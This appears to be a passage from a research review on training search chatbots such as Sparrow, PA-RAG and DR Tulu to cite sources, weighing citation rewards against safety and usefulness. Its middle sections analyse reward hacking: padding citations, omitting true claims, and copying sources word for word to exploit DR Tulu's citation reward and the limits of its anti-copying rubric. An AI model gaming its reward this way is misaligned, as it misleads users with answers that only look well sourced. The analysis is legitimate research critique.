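Sparrow broke more rules under this kind of questioning when the researchers trained it on preferences alone, without adding the rule scores to the reward. This is probably because people choosing the most useful reply tend to prefer an answer to a refusal. Someone who asks whether to sell their shares will usually find "yes, because..." more useful than an explanation that the chatbot doesn't give financial advice. A model that learns only from such choices becomes more willing to answer, even when the rules forbid it.

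*SafeSearch* (2025) found the same tension in search agents, which are language models that can search repeatedly before they answer. Agents trained to answer questions well were more likely to produce harmful output, which was associated with unsafe search queries. The paper's remedy also combines rewards for safety and usefulness, but it adds a penalty for unsafe queries and a reward for safe ones. The resulting agent produced over 90% less harmful output than one trained only for usefulness, and it answered ordinary questions about as well. Usefulness training had made the comparison agent less safe, so part of the reduction only reverses this effect. The researchers tested only small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

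Judging by the list of rules, Sparrow's reward has no rule about what to search for. This probably mattered less in 2022, because each reply used one query and one extract. Catching a problem at the query becomes more useful as a system does more searching before it answers.

### Good evidence for a bad reply

Search results sometimes helped Sparrow break its rules. If a user asked for medical advice or tried to get it to endorse a stereotype, the search could return a convincing extract supporting the forbidden reply. Health websites often list doses, and many web pages make sweeping claims about groups of people.

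The evidence can then do harm by making the user more likely to believe the reply. It also makes the system more likely to choose that reply, because the preference model has learned that people like well-supported answers to factual questions. The dose in the earlier example would break the rule even though it would count as grounded and get full marks for citation recall and precision.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser used harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia to show how much difference a supporting document can make. They rated safety and checked whether each model gave the answer in the article.

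| Model | Harmful questions answered correctly, no documents | With the article that contains the answer | With unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 3.2% |

A link to the article would have supported most of these answers, and nobody had tampered with the encyclopedia. The low figures in the last column don't necessarily mean that the models became more careful, since a model may refuse because it can't find the answer in the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that such a refusal shouldn't count as safety in the same way as one where the model is unwilling to give the answer.

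Restricting the search to harmless pages wouldn't prevent all unsafe replies either. In the experiment by An and colleagues, 81.8% of the unsafe answers that Llama-3-8B gave with retrieved documents came from documents rated safe. This is a reason to check the reply itself, as Sparrow's rule model does, whatever the quality of the source.

Whether a sourced reply about medicine counts as bad depends on the rule. Under DeepMind's rule, quoting a dose from a reliable health service is a violation, although many people would find the reply useful and safer than a guess. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left medical and legal advice out of their test because the category is often poorly defined and depends heavily on context. A developer with a narrower rule, such as one that allows general information but not a diagnosis, would see less conflict between citation and safety. The conflict over stereotypes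 is harder to remove by changing the rule, because a page that supports a stereotype doesn't make the stereotype any fairer to the people it describes.

Checking one reply at a time also misses harms that appear only across many replies. A chatbot could obey the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. The researchers tested for such patterns with questions about people from different groups, and found that reinforcement learning made the patterns slightly worse. On questions without enough information to answer, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 is balanced and 1 means the model always favors the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to come from the trained model saying "I don't know" less often. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind safety researcher who worked on Sparrow, told VentureBeat in *Why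 DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that the company hadn't released Sparrow because it had many biases and other flaws.

### The same reply with and without a source

Sparrow comes closest of these early systems to being a pleasant, safe chatbot that cites its sources, but the study doesn't show how citing sources affects the conversation. People preferred Sparrow overall to the original chatbot. The two differ in preference training, rule training, reranking and access to search, and any of these differences could be the reason.

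The four-way comparisons don't isolate the effect of citation either. The model wrote the replies with evidence after reading a search result, so their content also differed. If people chose a sourced reply about the space station, they may have liked seeing the extract, or they may have liked the more precise answer that came from reading it. This is no problem for training, where the reason for the preference doesn't matter. To measure the effect of citation, the researchers would have needed to show people the same words with and without the extract, in casual conversation as well as for factual questions. They would also have needed separate ratings for qualities such as interest and naturalness, because a single vote for the best reply can't show whether evidence made it more useful but slightly duller.

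Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, tried to separate these effects statistically. They analyzed 12,249 choices that researchers had made between pairs of answers to scientific questions. Both answers in a pair had citations and drew on the same retrieved documents, and the analysis allowed for differences in length and content. It measured the number of citations and also their diversity, using the formula

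$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Four citations to one paper give a diversity of 0, and four citations to four papers give 2.

People preferred answers that cited a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in diversity raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase for the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. Unique content had a slightly larger effect, at 4.2 points. A much smaller set of 169 comparisons showed the same pattern, and people in that set also marked answers down when the numbers in the text didn't match the list of references.

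This seems to contradict *Search Arena*, where answers with more citations won more often, but the voters differed. In the newer data, they were researchers judging scientific answers, who may have found repeated references to the same paper distracting, while *Search Arena*'s voters were ordinary users asking all kinds of questions. The newer analysis also accounts for the overlap in content between two answers. Neither result shows whether a reply is better with one source or none, which is the choice Sparrow makes at every turn.

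Chatbots trained on ratings from language models instead of people may learn different citation habits. Hou and colleagues had four models judge the same pairs, and all four favored diverse citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, but they differed on the number of citations. The same increase in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points with people and by 12.8 points with Skywork, the only one of the four built as a reward model. None of the models could open the sources. A chatbot trained on Skywork's judgments would probably learn to cite less than people want.

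## Search assistants trained with reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow were all trained on human comparisons of answers. Newer research assistants still search before they write, but language models now do much of the scoring, which makes it affordable to grade a million answers. How an assistant learns to cite therefore depends on what the scoring model checks. In DR Tulu, an openly documented system, reinforcement learning improved both the citations and the answers. However, its citation reward has loopholes, and its tests provide little evidence about conversation.

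### Rewarding the answer or the evidence

The simplest reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes Search-R1, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2025, as an example of this approach. Search-R1's developers trained it mainly on questions with short answers.

A reward based only on correct answers does not encourage a model to cite sources. Suppose the question is who coined the word "philately". One model finds Georges Herpin in an encyclopedia and links to the page, another gives his name from memory without a citation, and a third names him but links to a page about coins. All three earn a reward of 1. None of the open research agents that Shao and colleagues used for comparison, including Search-R1, produced citations. As described earlier, rewarding correct answers also had no measurable effect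 on citation faithfulness.

Search-R1 and DR Tulu both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. In the usual version, answer $i$ gets an "advantage" of

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation means that a tiny lead can matter a great deal. If seven answers score 0.80 and an eighth scores 0.83, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.6, exactly as it would if it had scored 1.00. A model can therefore learn a trick that earns only a few hundredths of a point.

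Rewarding a model for matching a reference answer works badly for long answers, because there are many good ways to write an overview of a subject. Search-R1, which was trained to give short answers, scored −0.1 out of 100 on HealthBench, a medical test that deducts marks for harmful content. The test is harsh for such a model, but the score shows why developers wanted another kind of reward.

### PA-RAG trained one skill at a time

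An earlier approach to training models to cite used pairs of better and worse answers. In *PA-RAG*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained three Llama models to answer questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages. The models first learned to imitate about 59,000 ChatGPT answers with corrected citations. Three rounds of preference training then taught them to use all the relevant passages, ignore irrelevant ones and cite the right ones.

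Wu and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a chosen answer $c$ and a rejected answer $r$, DPO adjusts the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(g_c-g_r)}}$$

where $g$ is how much the logarithm of an answer's probability has risen since the start of the round, and $\beta$ is a constant. The model therefore learns to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one.

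To correct a citation, the system first uses an entailment model to check whether the cited passages support the claim. If they don't, it tries every combination of the available passages (31 for five passages). It then removes any citation that the claim doesn't need. In the last round of training, the chosen and rejected versions have the same text up to a faulty citation and differ only in that citation, so the model can learn to cite without also learning to prefer different wording.

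The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on ALCE's ambiguous factual questions. Fluency is the MAUVE score, an automated measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing.

| After | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 35.6 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 80.1 |
| Imitation | 38.0 | 75.7 | 70.2 | 85.0 |
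| Using relevant passages | 44.0 | 77.7 | 68.3 | 83.9 |
| Ignoring irrelevant passages | 46.4 | 75.3 | 71.6 | 84.8 |
| Citing the right passages | 46.2 | 77.7 | 76.8 | 85.4 |

The model learned to cite mostly through imitation. Preference training then added eight points of correctness and nearly seven points of citation precision. When the researchers skipped the first round and went straight to teaching the model to ignore irrelevant passages, correctness fell from 38.0 to 25.9, probably because the model also started ignoring useful passages.

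The citation round raised fluency by 0.7 to 2.5 points in all three models. Over the whole process, the 13-billion-parameter model's fluency rose from 72.4 to 82.2 and the Llama 3 model's from 82.3 to 83.2. Some other rounds lowered fluency. For example, the Llama 3 model's score fell five points when it was trained to ignore irrelevant passages.

These results suggest that citation training needn't make text less fluent, but they don't show that the models stayed good to talk to. MAUVE doesn't measure whether a reply suits the conversation, and ChatGPT was instructed to write the training answers in an "unbiased and journalistic tone". The trained models' answers also sometimes include more than the question requires. When asked who played Ingrid in *Dr. Quinn, Medicine Woman*, the 13-billion-parameter model named the wrong actress before preference training. Afterwards it correctly named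 both actresses who had played her, but also said who had played a different character.

The citation scores may be somewhat inflated, because the same entailment model corrected the training citations and graded the results. Yu and colleagues describe similar preference training for Front, with better answers from GPT and worse ones from a weaker model. Reinforcement learning of any kind was less common than supervised fine-tuning in the research that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, but their search ended in February 2025, before most of the systems in this section appeared.

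### How DR Tulu searches and learns

DR Tulu comes from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and several other institutions. It has 8 billion parameters and started as Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. It has tools to search the web, open web pages and search the text of scientific papers, and it selects which one to use next. On a set of scientific questions, it used the paper search 90% of the time. On a more general set, about 55% of its tool calls were web searches or page visits.

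Every passage that DR Tulu's tools return has an identifier. In its answer, the model puts each sourced claim inside tags that include the passage's identifier. This lets a reader go straight to the passage, whereas most commercial systems link only to the page. It also makes invented sources easy to detect, because their identifiers don't match anything the tools returned.

The model was first trained to imitate about 16,000 worked examples of searching, reasoning and answering with citations, most of them written by GPT-5. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. At each step it generated eight answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about a million answers over 4,000 steps. The imitation stage took 136 hours of processor time, and reinforcement learning took about 27,000.

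### A marking scheme that changes during training

Most of DR Tulu's reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the mark and $w_k$ the weight of criterion $k$. Faults have negative weights, so they reduce the top of the fraction but don't count in the bottom.

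Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and a language model writes criteria based on the results. This makes the criteria more specific. Of the criteria written after a search, 56% included a particular fact that the answer should contain, compared with 22% of those written from memory. A model can satisfy a vague criterion such as "discusses benchmarks" with a passing mention, but to satisfy "mentions benchmarks A and B" it has to find those specific benchmarks.

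During training, another language model compares the eight answers to each question and adds criteria that separate the good ones from the bad. The system keeps up to five of these criteria per question, choosing those on which the answers' marks vary most. Reinforcement learning with the original criteria provided most of the benefit, and updating them raised average scores by up to two more points.

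### What the citation reward checks

DR Tulu also gets small rewards for searching up to three times and for using the right format, along with a larger calculation for its citations. A language model splits the answer into claims and gives each one two marks:

- Support, $r$, is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A claim with no citation gets 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.
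- Relevance, $p$, is 1 if the cited passages, taken together, are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim with no citation gets 1.

The score for each claim is the harmonic mean of the two marks, $f = 2rp/(r+p)$, or 0 if both are 0. The citation reward is

$$0.6 \times \text{average of } f + 0.4 \times \text{share of cited identifiers that exist}$$

A partly supported claim with a relevant source gets about 0.67. A claim with an irrelevant source gets 0, although citing a real identifier still raises the second part of the reward. If the answer has no citations, the second part is 0.

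For a dialogue model, the rule for uncited claims is an improvement on ALCE's, because a remark that needs no source gets full marks.

### Raising the reward without better evidence

An example shows how a model could exploit such a reward. Suppose an answer about the history of stamps makes four claims. Two have full support, one has partial support and one needs a source but has none. The claims average 0.67, and all the cited identifiers exist, so the citation reward is 0.80. Suppose the rubric also gives the answer 0.80 for usefulness, and the total reward is

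$$0.7 \times \text{usefulness} + 0.3 \times \text{citation reward}$$

The weights and usefulness scores are invented, but the citation reward follows DR Tulu's formula.

| Change to the answer | Usefulness | Citation reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Find a good source for each weak claim | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Attach every retrieved passage to every claim | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
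| Replace the weak claims with copied sentences | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Leave out the weak claims | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Add two obvious remarks that need no source | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The formula judges the relevance of all the passages together, so a model that attaches every passage gets the same reward as one that attaches only the right one, provided the right one is among them. Liu and colleagues' measure of precision would penalize this because it counts each citation separately. With these weights, leaving out weak claims also raises the reward unless usefulness falls by more than about 0.09. Leaving them out is sometimes right, but the formula rewards it even when the claims are true and the user wanted to know them.

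Shao and colleagues give an example of reward hacking in which a model copies retrieved text word for word to maximize citation precision. They address this by adding a negative criterion to the rubric. Suppose there are three positive criteria, each with a weight of 1, and a copied answer earns 2.5 of the 3 possible points, for a score of 0.83. A criterion against copying with a weight of −1 would reduce the score to 0.50. This loss is larger than anything the answer could gain from better citations.

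This defense fails when the model copies in all eight answers to a question. The answers then get the same mark on the criterion against copying, and the system discards any added criterion that doesn't help to rank them. The defense therefore works best while copying is still uncommon. The paper doesn't report how often DR Tulu copied or how much the negative criteria reduced copying.

The evidence for negative criteria comes from a small experiment on a different problem. The researchers repeatedly trained a model on a single request to write a survey of a research field, and some of its answers contained Python code. Fixed criteria did nothing to discourage this, but with changing criteria the system began to penalize the code and the model produced less of it.

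In a larger test, higher reward again did not mean better quality. A model that skipped the imitation stage got a higher training reward than DR Tulu but did much worse on outside benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to get high scores from the particular language model that graded its answers. They also note that the benchmarks used different criteria, which may explain some of the gap.

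### Better citations and better answers

The table shows DR Tulu's scores at three points. The first four rows come from ScholarQA-CS2, a set of 100 scientific questions, and the next four from DeepResearch Bench, which covers general topics in English and Chinese.

| | Qwen3-8B with search | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 53.7 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
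| Citation recall | 40.3 | 51.6 | 71.6 |
| Required content covered | 42.8 | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Relevance | 92.1 | 91.0 | 98.8 |
| Comprehensiveness | 14.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 |
| Depth | 8.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 |
| Following instructions | 29.5 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| Readability | 24.4 | 39.5 | 42.4 |
| HealthBench | 5.9 | 38.1 | 52.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded these two benchmarks and a different model graded the training answers, so DR Tulu can't have done well only by learning the preferences of its training judge. These results compare the same system before and after training, so they are better evidence that good citations and useful answers can go together than the 2023 correlation was.

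The overall score on the scientific questions is the average of the first four rows, so half of it measures citations. Citations account for 11.3 of the 16 points that DR Tulu gained from reinforcement learning. They also account for nearly all of its 42-point lead over Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger open model that gives no citations. On content and relevance alone, DR Tulu averages 95.6 and Tongyi 93.0.

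The table doesn't show how much the citation reward contributed. To test this, the researchers split the training into two runs after step 650 and turned off the citation reward in one. At step 1,300, the run with the reward averaged 60.6 across four benchmarks and the run without it averaged 61.2. On the scientific questions, the scores were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. If precision and recall had both fallen by ten points, the scientific score would have dropped by about five, so turning off the reward did no obvious harm to the citations.

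Shao and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the rubric. This is probably true of answer quality, but the test can't show that the citation reward is unnecessary, because both runs had already included 650 steps with the reward and thousands of cited examples to imitate. In the main run, the researchers turned the reward off at step 650 because it had stopped helping and was slowing down training. They turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. The model seems to keep citing well for a while without the reward, then gradually get worse. A proper test would leave out the citation reward from the start and report precision and recall separately.

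The method doesn't depend on an expensive judge. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote and marked the criteria itself, and 59.6 when GPT models did.

### How commercial assistants compared

Shao and colleagues also report scores for several commercial assistants. The table includes Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed sequence of steps built around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The readability scores come from DeepResearch Bench, and the other scores come from the scientific questions.

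| | Citation precision | Citation recall | Content covered | Citations per answer | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 | 36 | 42.4 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4 | 81.2 | 88.1 | 61 | 38.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 | 91.5 | 80 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.8 | 45.6 | 92.3 | 28 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 68.5 | 29.4 | 83.1 | 9 | 49.0 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 47.3 | 37.6 | 91.6 | | 44.3 |

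The four products from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all had citation recall below 50%, though most covered the required content about as well as DR Tulu. Their answers often contained the right information without adequate sources. OpenAI Deep Research gave more than twice as many citations as DR Tulu but had much lower recall, partly because its answers were over three times as long.

The comparison favors DR Tulu in some ways. The commercial products linked to whole pages, while DR Tulu supplied the exact passages. For at least some of those products, the researchers had to download the text themselves, so a page that failed to load properly could count against the product. DR Tulu was also trained on questions from OpenScholar, an earlier project on the same kind of scientific question. But GPT-5 reached only 42.5% precision and 33.7% recall when it used DR Tulu's search tools, so the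 tools alone don't explain DR Tulu's good citations.

These scores are for products from 2025 and don't measure the models that have replaced them. Long scientific reports contain many more claims that need a source than short answers do, so the low recall doesn't mean that citation had got worse since the 2023 audit.

The two systems with the best citations were also the least readable. Across the six systems, the correlation between citation precision and readability is −0.53, but this could easily be chance with so few systems, which also differ in size and design. DR Tulu's readability rose by 2.9 points during the training that raised its precision by 25, so better citations don't have to make an answer harder to read.

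Anyone repeating such a comparison should expect somewhat different results. Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice, a week apart, and on average only six of the top ten results matched. When they ran GPT-4.1 twice on the same health questions, the scores for individual answers differed by an average of 17 points. Marking the same answers twice changed the overall score by less than one point. Most of the noise therefore comes from searching and writing, and auditors who ask each question once can't conclude much about any single answer.

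### Reports are not conversations

The closest measure of conversational quality in *DR Tulu* is the readability of long reports. The researchers chose training questions that needed extensive research. They gave "hello" as an example of a worthless question, and their filter also excluded creative writing. DR Tulu therefore had little chance to learn when a reply should be short, playful or free of sources. It can still answer short factual questions, and reinforcement learning raised its average score on three sets of them from 58.0% to 61.3%.

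Some of DR Tulu's published answers repeat themselves in a way that would be tiresome in a chat. One lists three disorders linked to a gene, then lists them again inside a citation tag. The GPT-5 answer that the paper prints as a training example has the same kind of repetition, so DR Tulu probably learned it by imitation. The repetition also makes a citation look better than it is, because the tagged sentence can stay close to the source while the sentence before it claims more than the source does.

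More seriously, the gene answer cites the same passage, from a page about an inherited form of migraine, as suggesting "gene-dose interactions" in one place and "multi-domain effects" in another. A passage that short is unlikely to support both claims. The answer does usefully state that the search found no direct experiments on the genetic variant in question.

Safety is harder to judge. DR Tulu's reward has no separate term for it, and the filter removed unsafe requests from the training questions. The rise in its HealthBench score is encouraging because the test penalizes harmful content. But answers can also gain marks by covering more of what the medical experts wanted, so the score alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding harm. *SafeSearch* found that training search agents to be useful made them more likely to produce harmful output, which is a good reason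 to test usefulness and safety separately.
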